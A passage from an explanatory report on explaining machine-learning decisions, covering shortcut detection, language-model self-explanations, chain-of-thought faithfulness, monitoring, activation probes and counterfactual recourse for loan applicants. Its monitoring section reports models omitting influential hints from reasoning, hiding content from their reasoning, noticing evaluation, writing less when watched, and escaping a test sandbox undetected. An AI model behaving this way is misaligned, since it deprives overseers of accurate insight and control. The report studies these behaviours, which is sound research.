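SpRAy also found a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Their neural network needed square images, so the software padded the edges of photographs that weren't square. Around aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. This is better evidence of discovery than the planted tags, because nobody knew about the padding beforehand. But grouping heatmaps can't recover what they leave out. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies* notes that attributions can miss a model's sensitivity to geometric transformations, and a change such as rotation has no particular place in the image for a heatmap to highlight.

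TCAV requires the user to list the concepts to test, whereas newer methods look for recurring concepts themselves. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes a method that explains which moments of a recording led to a prediction, then searches these explanations for recurring sounds. A person reviews the resulting list. The researchers built datasets with and without misleading correlations and report that the method reliably uncovered the shortcuts, such as using laughter to predict applause. The reviewer still has to recognise that the listed sound is laughter and not applause.

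*BlueGlass* (2025) looks for wrong signals inside the model. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activations as a combination of a few units from a large set. A person then looks at the 64 image regions that activate each unit most. In a model that locates objects in photographs, one unit responded strongly to regions containing hands, which *BlueGlass* interprets as a spurious concept. A developer would still have to change the hands in some images to find out whether the model's detections depend on them.

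Recent tests also vary the strength of the shortcut, which is more demanding than checking whether an explanation can find a strong one. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut at 11 rates, from 0% to 100%, and checked whether attributions to real concepts followed the model's actual reliance on them. PCBM, an established method, failed badly on photographs of faces, with a correlation of −0.84 between the two. At a rate of 100%, the classifier's accuracy on images without the shortcut collapsed, so the concept attributions should have shrunk. Instead, they rose sharply because the simple surrogate that PCBM fits to the concepts produced arbitrarily large weights.

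*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds a coloured patch to the corner of dog photographs at 17 different rates. Its explanations identify the pixels in training images that affected a prediction, so they could lead a developer to the flawed data. But the experimenters tested for the shortcut by putting the same patch on photographs of ships, and a developer who didn't know about the patch would have no such photographs to start from.

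### What simpler checks find

The first sign of trouble with the COVID-19 models was their low accuracy on X-rays from other sites, which could be found without explanation tools. Testing a model at another site requires labelled cases from that site but very little computation. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) retested published models on data from several hospitals, and its results contradicted the original reports, many of which had given AUCs above 0.90.

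A fall in accuracy at another site could have causes other than a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues checked for some of these by trying simpler models and by counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the gap remained. Some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from the front or the back, about as well at other hospitals as at their own. A model that uses these signals could keep its accuracy there without detecting the disease. The asthma rule would probably also stay accurate at other hospitals, since they too treat such patients intensively.

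Removing a suspected signal from the test data is easier than testing the model at another hospital. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) did this with chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A drain in an X-ray is a sign that someone has already made the diagnosis, and performance fell when images with drains were removed from the test data. The check works only if someone thinks to test for drains and knows which images contain them.

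Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they build a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) trained "detective" models to recognise particular shortcuts, such as differences in sharpness or contrast. If a detective can tell positive from negative X-rays, the shortcut is in the data. The detectives found differences in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Detectives can't rule out shortcuts they weren't trained to find. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) provides free software for a broader but less specific check, which summarises a large collection and picks out images for a person to review.

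Explanations take more computation when they require training separate models. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and vice versa, so that the changes would show what distinguished the two collections. The networks altered the markers and image borders, but they also altered the lungs, which showed that the images contained real signs of disease that a model could learn. Each network took about a week to train, compared with about five hours for the classifier.

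Even simple checks are not routine. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* (2026) tested a COVID-19 classifier on images from a separate hospital, but acknowledges that it made no attribution maps and didn't try covering the markers, the borders or everything outside the lungs. Covering the markers and running the classifier again would probably have taken much less work than collecting the second hospital's images.

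## Explanations of large language models

A lender could also give its applications to a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model could read the form, a covering letter and bank statements, then write a decision and, unlike a boosted tree, an explanation. But it produces the explanation the same way it produces any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes how the model reached the decision.

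### Attributions for words

A language model's inputs are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Attribution methods can delete or replace tokens, but they work better on tables. Income means the same thing on every application form, so software can swap in other applicants' incomes and average the results. The 57th token of one letter has no counterpart in the next, so there is no average letter to use as a baseline. Deleting tokens leaves broken sentences, and a model's response to those may reveal little about how it handles normal ones. Text also has far more inputs than a typical table row, and 1,000 tokens form about 10³⁰¹ groups, which is too many to test. If the model replies to those 1,000 tokens with 200 of its own, a full explanation needs an attribution for every pair of input and output tokens, or 200,000 in all.

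Words also change each other's meaning. Suppose a letter contains the phrase "never missed a payment", and the model adds 1 point for the whole phrase, subtracts 2 for "missed a payment" without "never", and adds nothing for "never" alone. "Never" adds 0 points if it is included before "missed a payment" and 3 if it is included after, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.5. "Missed a payment" adds −2 or 1, so its value is −0.5. The two values correctly add up to 1, but an applicant who sees −0.5 next to "missed a payment" may think the model misread her letter. Treating the phrase as a single input solves this problem, but in a long letter someone has to decide which words belong together, and the relevant ones may be pages apart.

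Explanations of a language model can also draw on the reasons it gives when asked, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and its activations, the numbers its layers compute.

### Asking the model for its reasons

If a model's stated reasons are accurate, they should help someone predict what it will do in a similar case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests this by having one model answer a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. A second model then tries to predict what the first would answer if some of the patient's details were different. The explanations improved these predictions for every model in the study. The paper also reports that models have an advantage in explaining themselves, because their explanations contain information that an outside observer doesn't have.

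In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models to make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a person of a certain age and education earns more than $50,000. They then asked each model to change the details so that it would have predicted the opposite, and gave it the changed details in a new conversation to check whether its prediction flipped.

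Mayne and colleagues also tested whether the changes were small. This is very hard to measure in free text, because nobody can try every possible edit to find the smallest one that works. They therefore used three small tables, on incomes, house prices and heart disease, that contained every combination of a few features. They collected each model's predictions for all the rows so that they could find the nearest row with the opposite prediction.

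| Instruction to the model | Changes that flipped the prediction (income table) | Changes that were the smallest possible (all tables) |
|---|---|---|
| Change the details so that the prediction flips | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| Make the smallest change that flips it | 36.3% | 14.9% |

When OpenAI's o3 was not told to keep its changes small, they flipped its prediction every time, but they exceeded the smallest change that would have worked by an average of 16% to 50% of the table's full span. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the table 46% of the time, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. When told to keep its changes small, it flipped its prediction only about 40% of the time, although those successful changes overshot by only 1% or 2%.

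Suppose a language model followed the lender's formula exactly and had to explain why the applicant with an income of 30 was refused. The correct answer is that an income of 34 would have been enough. Answering 80 would also be true, but could discourage her from trying. Answering 32 would be false, since her score would be 3.2 − 2.0 + 0.6 = 1.8, and the lender would refuse her again if she relied on it.

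Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these errors. The models trained to reason at length could pick the closest of four rows 98% to 100% of the time, so they could measure a change. Unstable predictions weren't the main cause either. When the researchers reworded one model's prediction task in 50 ways, 91.4% of its failed changes still failed under every wording. In 30 samples of written reasoning from another model, they found that it never tried to predict its own answer and reasoned as if some external model had made the prediction. Explicit instructions to predict its own behaviour raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

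There was no clear link between a model's general ability and its results, but all seven models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better. The findings are compatible with those of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, because an explanation can be right that a higher income would help, which improves predictions on average, and still be wrong about how much higher it has to be. A lender can easily check a proposed change by running the altered application through the model before sending the advice.

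A model's statements about what should matter are an even weaker guide to its decisions. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), language models answered that gender should not influence immigration decisions, but when they had to choose between hypothetical applicants, they slightly favored women. Such an answer doesn't strictly explain any decision, though an applicant would probably take it as an assurance.

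### Hints in written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers have tested whether it is by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, so a complete account of its reasoning should include the hint.

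*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method of testing models' explanations with hints to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that suggested answers and similar cues changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. In another experiment, training that rewarded only outcomes led models to use hints more often, but they mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

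Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions. The rate at which models disclosed the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This rate depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. The models least often disclosed hints that pushed them to stay consistent with an earlier answer (35.5% of the time).

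These percentages also depend on who or what judges the text. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the professor's opinion, some of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. One likely reason is that a model can mention the professor without stating that the professor's view determined its answer.

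People affected by a decision usually see only the final answer. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compared the answers with the reasoning behind them, using keywords such as "professor" or "leaked" to detect mentions of the hint. The table covers 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

| Mentioned in the reasoning | Mentioned in the answer | Share of cases |
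|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 0.5% |
| No | No | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale mentioned the hint in its reasoning more often than any other model, but was among the models that mentioned it least often in their answers. In 92.5% of its cases, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B didn't mention the hint in any of its 819 answers. Keyword matching probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the reasoning often runs to thousands of tokens and can include words such as "source" or "pattern" for unrelated reasons. But that can't easily explain why the gap is 94.7% for one model and 19.6% for another. Young suggests that the gap comes from training rather than intentional deception. If developers reward only correct answers, a model may learn to leave suspicious details out of the visible answer but keep them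 in the reasoning, where they are useful.

Planted hints are artificial, and *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) applies a similar idea to decisions about people. Language models act as loan officers, recruiters or university admissions officers, and the method searches for details that change their decisions but don't appear in their reasoning. Suppose a lender changes applicants' marital status in copies of 500 applications, and 30 approvals become refusals while 10 refusals become approvals. If marital status made no difference, the two numbers should be about equal. McNemar's test compares them:

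(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

Chance would produce a result this large about 0.2% of the time. A lender that tests 20 details would need a stricter threshold than the usual 5%, such as 5% / 20 = 0.25%, and this result would still pass. The method then discards any detail mentioned in the reasoning. In the hiring task, biases remained after this step, and an auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed them.

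### Monitoring what language models write

A model's written reasoning can help a deployer even if it is incomplete. According to Young's review, Baker and colleagues argue that a monitor only needs text that tends to reveal problems, not a perfect record of the computation. The monitor is often a second language model that reads the first model's reasoning, actions or both, and can block an action before it causes harm. For example, a lender's monitor could hold back any loan refusal whose reasoning mentions the applicant's religion or a missed payment that isn't in the file.

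The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), with co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommends investing in monitoring models' written reasoning, but warns that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor this reasoning might be fragile.

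In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' limited control over their reasoning text as reassuring. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that two common training methods, training with rewards and training on text written by other models, can increase this control. It also found that models that are better at predicting text can solve harder problems without writing any reasoning. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

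In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives some of the figures. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at following instructions to leave specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. A loan decision takes much less than 40 minutes of thought, so a language model could plausibly make one without writing down what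 determined it.

Monitors that see only actions also have limits. In one simulated test, models tried to leave a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can do. 凤凰网 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without setting off the alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, in the least protected sandbox. The monitor caught nearly every attempt that required the most complex actions.

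Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. In 96% of runs in another pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when they knew they were being monitored.

None of these findings means that newer models misbehave more. Models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor, as Mills (2026) writes in the Axios article *AI models are becoming unknowable*. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

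### Reading a model's activations

A deployer with access to a model's internals doesn't have to rely on what it writes. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations. To train one, developers run the model on texts they have labelled, such as harmful and harmless requests, and save the activations from one layer as a list of numbers, h. For a simple probe, they then choose weights w and a constant b so that

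p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

is close to 1 for the harmful requests and close to 0 for the others.

A probe needs little extra computation because, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains, the model has already computed the activations. With 4,000 activations, the probe's formula takes about 4,000 multiplications per token, while a second language model with ten billion parameters would take roughly ten billion. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that a probe can also score each token as the model writes it, so a deployer can intervene partway through a harmful answer.

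The Gemini paper describes an attempt to make probes good enough for a product with real users. The researchers used probes to detect requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, which are common in real use. In November 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* still listed obstacles to the wide adoption of probes. One is accuracy, because legitimate security work can look much like an attack. Another is that checking every token is practical only if developers build the probe into the software that runs the model.

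False alarms matter a lot when a probe screens a million requests. If 100 of them are harmful, and the probe flags 99% of those and 1% of the rest, it will flag 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of its alarms will be false. A deployer could still save money by sending only the flagged requests to a slower, more careful monitor.

A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but it can't show whether the model used it. If a loan applicant's letter mentions maternity leave, a probe could probably detect from the activations that she is a woman, whether or not her sex affected the decision. To find out whether it did, the lender would have to change that detail in the letter and run the application again.

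Each probe also answers only the question its developers trained it on. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that *BlueGlass* used to look for wrong signals in an image model, needs no list of questions. It approximates the activations as a sum:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_m d_m

Each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and each a is the strength of that direction for the current token. Training looks for the directions and strengths that minimise

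‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_m|)

where ĥ is the sum above. The first term penalises a poor approximation. The second pushes most of the strengths to zero, so that only a few directions are active for any token. Researchers usually call these directions features, but they are not inputs like income or age.

A person then labels each direction from examples, as with the image model. One direction might be active where a letter mentions late payments. A lender could then compare how often that direction is active in this month's applications and last month's, much as it could compare attributions, and investigate any unexpected change. But the label is a guess, and the approximation omits part of the activations, which may include the part that mattered. The method also takes more computation than probes do. With 64,000 directions and 4,000 activations, calculating the strengths takes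 about 256 million multiplications per token. A deployer might therefore use this method to investigate a sample of cases and use probes for continuous checks.

### What a refused applicant could learn

Suppose a language model rejects the loan applicant who owes 6 but whose form lists debts of 10. If she asks why, the model may reply that her debts are too high for her income. This answer gives her a rough idea of which facts counted against her, but any figure the model gives for the income she needs could be far too high or slightly too low.

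The written reasoning would help the loan applicant more, because it might well include the sentence "the applicant has debts of 10,000". She would see the clerk's mistake at once and could ask the lender to correct it. But the final answer may omit that detail, so she would need access to the reasoning itself. Even if the reasoning never mentions her age, her age could still have affected the result.

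The applicant could do very little with the activations. She couldn't interpret a probe's score without knowing how its developers trained and tested it, and a lender that rents its model from another company may not have access to the activations. An auditor could use them to look for a problem across thousands of applications, such as a direction that is active mostly when the model rejects older people. In her own case, the lender could correct the debt to 6, run the model again, and tell her whether the decision changes.

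## Finding the smallest change that would reverse a decision

A lender can have a computer run many altered versions of a rejected application through its model and report the one closest to the original that the model would approve. The result is a counterfactual explanation, such as "with an income of 34, you would have got the loan". In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people such explanations after every automated decision, favourable or not, because readers can use them without understanding the model.

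### The search

Training adjusts a model's parameters. Wachter and colleagues keep the parameters fixed and adjust the applicant's features instead. They look for the altered application x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original application, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one, y′ is the score she needs, and d is a distance. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving away from the original. The computer starts from a random x′, follows the gradients to reduce the total, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. The search can stop at an answer that is better than those near it but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

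The distance has to make an extra thousand of income comparable with an extra year in a job. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a person's value for feature k and the median value. A change therefore counts as small if people in the data commonly differ by that much.

The choice of distance measure greatly affects which change counts as smallest. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With squared differences and no scaling, the smallest change that would give this student an average prediction was to an exam score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible. With the scaled distance, only the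 exam score changed, to 34.9.

This search needs gradients, so it doesn't work directly on boosted trees. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 methods, including some that don't use gradients. Some gradient-free methods try many changes, which takes many queries and may miss the smallest change that works. Others use solvers that are guaranteed to find it but can become extremely slow on large datasets or models.

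### The applicant's nearest counterfactuals

Suppose the median absolute deviations among the lender's applicants are 10 for income, 4 for debt and 2 for years in the job. The refused applicant has an income of 30, debts of 10 and two years in the job, and she needs another 0.4 points.

| Feature | Change that adds 0.4 points | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 to 34 | 4 / 10 = 0.40 |
| Debt | 10 to 8 | 2 / 4 = 0.50 |
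| Years in job | 2 to 3.33 | 1.33 / 2 = 0.67 |

Her nearest counterfactual is an income of 34. Combining changes doesn't help, since getting half of the points from income and half from debt gives a distance of 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45.

The counterfactual search puts debt ahead of years in the job, but her attributions had them the other way round, at −0.4 for debt and −0.6 for years. The attributions are based on her difference from the average applicant, which is two thousand of debt and two years in the job, and a year changes the score more than a thousand of debt does. The search depends instead on how far a typical-sized change in each feature would move the score, which is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 points for debt and 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 for years in the job.

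Changing a feature can get an applicant the loan even if that feature's attribution is zero. Another applicant, with an income of 26, debts of 8 and two years in the job, also scores 1.6. Her debts are exactly average, so their attribution is zero, but paying them down to 6 would get her approved.

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020) tested how often changing a highly ranked feature alone reverses a decision. One of their datasets, German-Credit, describes bank borrowers with 20 features. When the search could change only one of the top three features according to LIME or SHAP, it found at most half of the counterfactuals requested, and often under 30%. When it could change only the other 17, it found almost all of them. Seventeen features offer more possibilities than one, but an applicant who hears only about the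 top three could miss most of her options. The results differed on LendingClub data because one feature, the company's own loan grade, dominated the model. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce a single counterfactual.

### Sparse, plausible and diverse answers

The closest counterfactual may still be of little use to the person who receives it, so later methods add further requirements.

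One desirable property of a counterfactual is sparsity, which means changing few features. Suppose the lender used the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared scaled changes. The nearest approved application would then have an income of 32, debts of 9.36 and 2.24 years in the job, which is three small changes to explain instead of one. The distance that Wachter and colleagues chose favours sparse answers. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for linear models, an unscaled version of this distance always allows a nearest counterfactual that changes only one feature. The disadvantage of sparsity is that the single change is larger, a raise of 4 instead of 2, and the applicant doesn't learn that the other features count.

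The altered case must also be plausible, meaning that it resembles real ones. Researchers can make an image classifier change its answer by altering a photograph so slightly that people hardly notice, but the result is not quite like any real photograph. Wachter and colleagues cite this as a warning that a counterfactual should be possible as well as close to the original case. In their law school example, the data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the search produced values such as 0.3. They fixed this by running the search once for each permitted value and keeping the closer result.

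A method called NICE stays near real data by finding the most similar real case with the opposite decision. It copies that case's values into the application, one feature at a time, until the decision changes. The altered applications tend to be further from the original. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on HELOC, a dataset of 10,000 people seeking credit secured on their homes. The average distance was 0.07 for the method of Wachter and colleagues, 0.30 for NICE, and 0.84 for a method that returns a real record. The Wachter method failed for about 8% of cases. According to Ahmed and colleagues, methods based on real cases are also limited by how dense and varied the data are, so an unusual applicant may get poor suggestions.

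The third requirement, diversity, gives the applicant several different options. The best-known tool for this is DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced. It searches for k counterfactuals c₁ to c_k together by minimising

(1/k) Σ loss(f(c_i)) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(c_i, x) − λ₂ det(K), where K_ij = 1 / (1 + d(c_i, c_j))

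The loss falls to zero once a counterfactual is safely past the threshold, because pursuing the highest possible score would require needlessly large changes. The determinant det(K) measures diversity. For two options a distance d apart, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

DiCE averages the scaled differences over all the features. For the loan applicant, "an income of 34" and "debts of 8" are 0.30 apart, which gives a determinant of 0.41. Replacing the debt option with "3.33 years in the job" raises the determinant to 0.46. The diversity term therefore favours waiting longer in the job, although paying off debt is closer to her present situation.

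In tests with ten options per person, DiCE's suggestions for LendingClub borrowers varied up to eleven times as much in their numerical features as those of simpler methods, but they were further from the original applications. When an ordinary search was restarted from random points on the COMPAS data, most of the ten results were duplicates or failed to reverse the prediction. DiCE can also suggest useless changes. For a single woman of 22 with a high-school education, whom a model predicted to earn at most $50,000, one option was to be a married man of 65 with a master's degree. Users can prevent such suggestions by fixing some features and limiting the range of others, but a person may still be unable to make a permitted change.

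*Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) combines closeness, sparsity, plausibility and diversity in one objective, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each.

### Who chooses the counterfactual

Even the lender's three-feature formula has infinitely many counterfactuals. For example, an income of 32 with debts of 9 would also be enough. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient reasons from necessary ones and concludes that nearly all existing tools produce one kind of sufficient reason. An applicant told that a higher income would be enough may wrongly assume that it is necessary.

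Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that the freedom to choose among these answers gives the deployer a new kind of power. Some of the choices look purely technical. A year in the job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. Suppose a second lender uses the same loan formula, but its applicants have more similar incomes, with a median absolute deviation of 5 instead of 10. The raise of 4 now has a distance of 0.8, so this lender would advise the same applicant to pay off debt.

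Neither lender's distance measures how practical a change would be for her. Waiting 16 months to reach 3.33 years in the job may take no extra effort, but it doesn't help if she needs the money now. The lender could give better advice if it knew about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because she would have to give up privacy to get advice that is supposed to increase her control over her life. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, also rejects using one cost function for everybody, and presents an interactive tool that lets people change the features themselves and see what happens.

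The lender may also prefer one answer for its own reasons. Suppose it offers loans at 15% interest to people who score at least 2.0 and at 8% to those who score at least 3.0. The applicant would need an income of 34 to get the 15% loan and 44 to get the 8% loan. If the lender mentions only the first figure, she may not realise that a cheaper loan exists. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could choose the target interest rate that earns it the most.

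Selective explanations can also hide discrimination. In the example from Wachter and colleagues, two of the five law students were Black, and the nearest counterfactual for each of them included being white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. A lender with several true counterfactuals could show an applicant only those about income and debt, and she might conclude that the decision had depended entirely on things she could control.

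Barocas and colleagues want deployers to at least disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest considering a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty lawyers owe their clients. Showing applicants several options, or letting them try out changes in a simulator, would leave less to the lender's discretion. However, they expect firms to resist this, because enough answers would reveal the model.

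### What counterfactuals reveal about the model

Three refused applicants could work out the lender's rule by comparing their letters, if they knew that it was linear. Suppose each letter states the income that would have been enough:

| Debts | Years in job | Income needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 34 |
| 5 | 2 | 24 |
| 10 | 4 | 28 |

Having 5 less debt lowers the required income by 10, so each unit of debt offsets two units of income. Two more years in the job lower it by 6, so each year is worth three units of income. The lender therefore approves anyone for whom income − 2 × debt + 3 × years is at least 20, which is its formula multiplied by ten.

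Otto and colleagues prove general versions of this result for linear models, including logistic regression. With p features, an outsider who can choose which applications to submit usually needs p + 1 counterfactuals to recover the model if the lender uses a distance like the one Wachter and colleagues proposed. If the lender uses a smooth distance, such as the straight-line one, a single counterfactual is enough. A distance that produces sparse answers therefore protects the model better. Under the straight-line distance, the applicant's nearest counterfactual changed her income by 2, her debts by −0.64 and her years in the job by 0.24. Dividing these by the squares of 10, 4 and 2 gives 0.02, −0.04 and 0.06, which are the lender's coefficients divided by five. Adding a safety margin to the advice roughly doubles the number of queries needed.

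These proofs assume exact answers, so letters with rounded figures would allow only an approximate copy. Outsiders can also copy nonlinear models. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) used counterfactuals to build faithful copies of black-box models with few queries. *DualCF* (2022) further reduced the number of queries by also requesting the counterfactual of each counterfactual.

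*DualCF* suggests several defences. A lender could monitor applications for suspicious patterns, or explain refusals but not approvals, which would block the second request. It could also add unnecessary features to the model and the explanations to mislead attackers, but these would also mislead honest applicants.

### What counterfactuals reveal about people in the training data

Counterfactuals can also reveal information about the people whose records were used to train the model. If a method returns real records, an applicant may receive another customer's details, though without a name. Even if it returns artificial records, an outsider may be able to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. If all the training records came from people who had been arrested, for example, this would reveal that the person had been arrested.

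Babaei and colleagues tried this without access to the model, using only a collection of released counterfactuals and a small sample of similar people. If the counterfactuals lie unusually close to someone's record, compared with how common such records are in the sample, the attacker concludes that the person was probably in the training data. The attack combines several tests of this kind. On COMPAS, the smallest dataset, its AUC was between 0.60 and 0.69, depending on how the counterfactuals were made. On the three larger datasets it was between 0.49 and 0.53, close to guessing. Even on COMPAS, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of people outside the training data, the attack identified at most 2.9% of the people in it.

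Babaei and colleagues conclude that realistic counterfactuals leak more, which would be another drawback of plausibility. The HELOC results fit this conclusion, since the attack did slightly better than guessing against the methods that use real records and no better against the others. But the largest leak in the study, the AUC of 0.69 on COMPAS, came from the method of Wachter and colleagues, which doesn't use real records to build its counterfactuals.

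Explanations other than counterfactuals can leak membership too, as *DeepLeak* (2026) notes. The usual defence is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to a computation that including or leaving out any one person's record hardly changes the result. *DeepLeak* cites a method that produces counterfactuals with this guarantee. *Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) combines differential privacy with active learning, which selects the most useful training records so that the model needs fewer of them. It reports a trade-off between leakage, model accuracy and explanation quality. Noise added during training also doesn't keep the finished model secret, so the three applicants could still work out the lender's formula from their letters.

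## From a reversed decision to steps a person can take

An applicant who learns that she would have got the loan with an income of 34 still doesn't know how to reach that income, or whether she can. Research on recourse looks for actions she could take to get approved.

### Why people need recourse

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, start from the long plans people make, in which each step is a means to the next. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to support her family, so a refusal upsets the whole plan. They cite a study of New Jersey drivers with suspended licences. Of these drivers, 42% lost their jobs, and 45% of those who did couldn't find another.

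In their account, having recourse means being able to count on reversing unfavorable decisions whenever they occur, which is more than getting one decision reversed. They compare it to friendship, which is valuable partly because a friend would still help if circumstances changed. A person with recourse can plan further ahead, even if no lender ever refuses her. For readers who prefer Kant's ethics, they add an argument from dignity. Respecting people means respecting their ability to choose goals and direct their own lives, and people can't exercise that ability without knowing what would change a decision.

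Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, use Amartya Sen's capability approach to ask what makes one piece of advice better than another. The approach judges how well off people are by what they are really free to do and be. Two people with the same resources may differ in this freedom. A person with depression, for example, may need more support than others to be equally motivated. Advice therefore gives an applicant recourse only if she could follow it given her health, money and social position. If the only route to a loan is long and difficult, she may decide against it and still have had recourse.

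Sullivan and Verreault-Julien conclude that recourse is a problem of recommendation rather than explanation, because an explanation may give people nothing to act on and useful advice may explain little of the decision. For example, a person refused a loan mainly because of her age might get advice about her debts that hides both the main reason and the model's bias. They want lenders to offer several options that differ in how much time and money they take, but not so many that people can't choose. Only 16 of the 60 methods in a survey they cite were designed to produce diverse options.

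Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that recourse usually starts from a fixed goal, such as credit or admission, and leaves out how that goal came to seem worth pursuing. The objection is stronger for a student choosing a career than for someone who already knows why she needs a loan.

### Permitted actions and their costs

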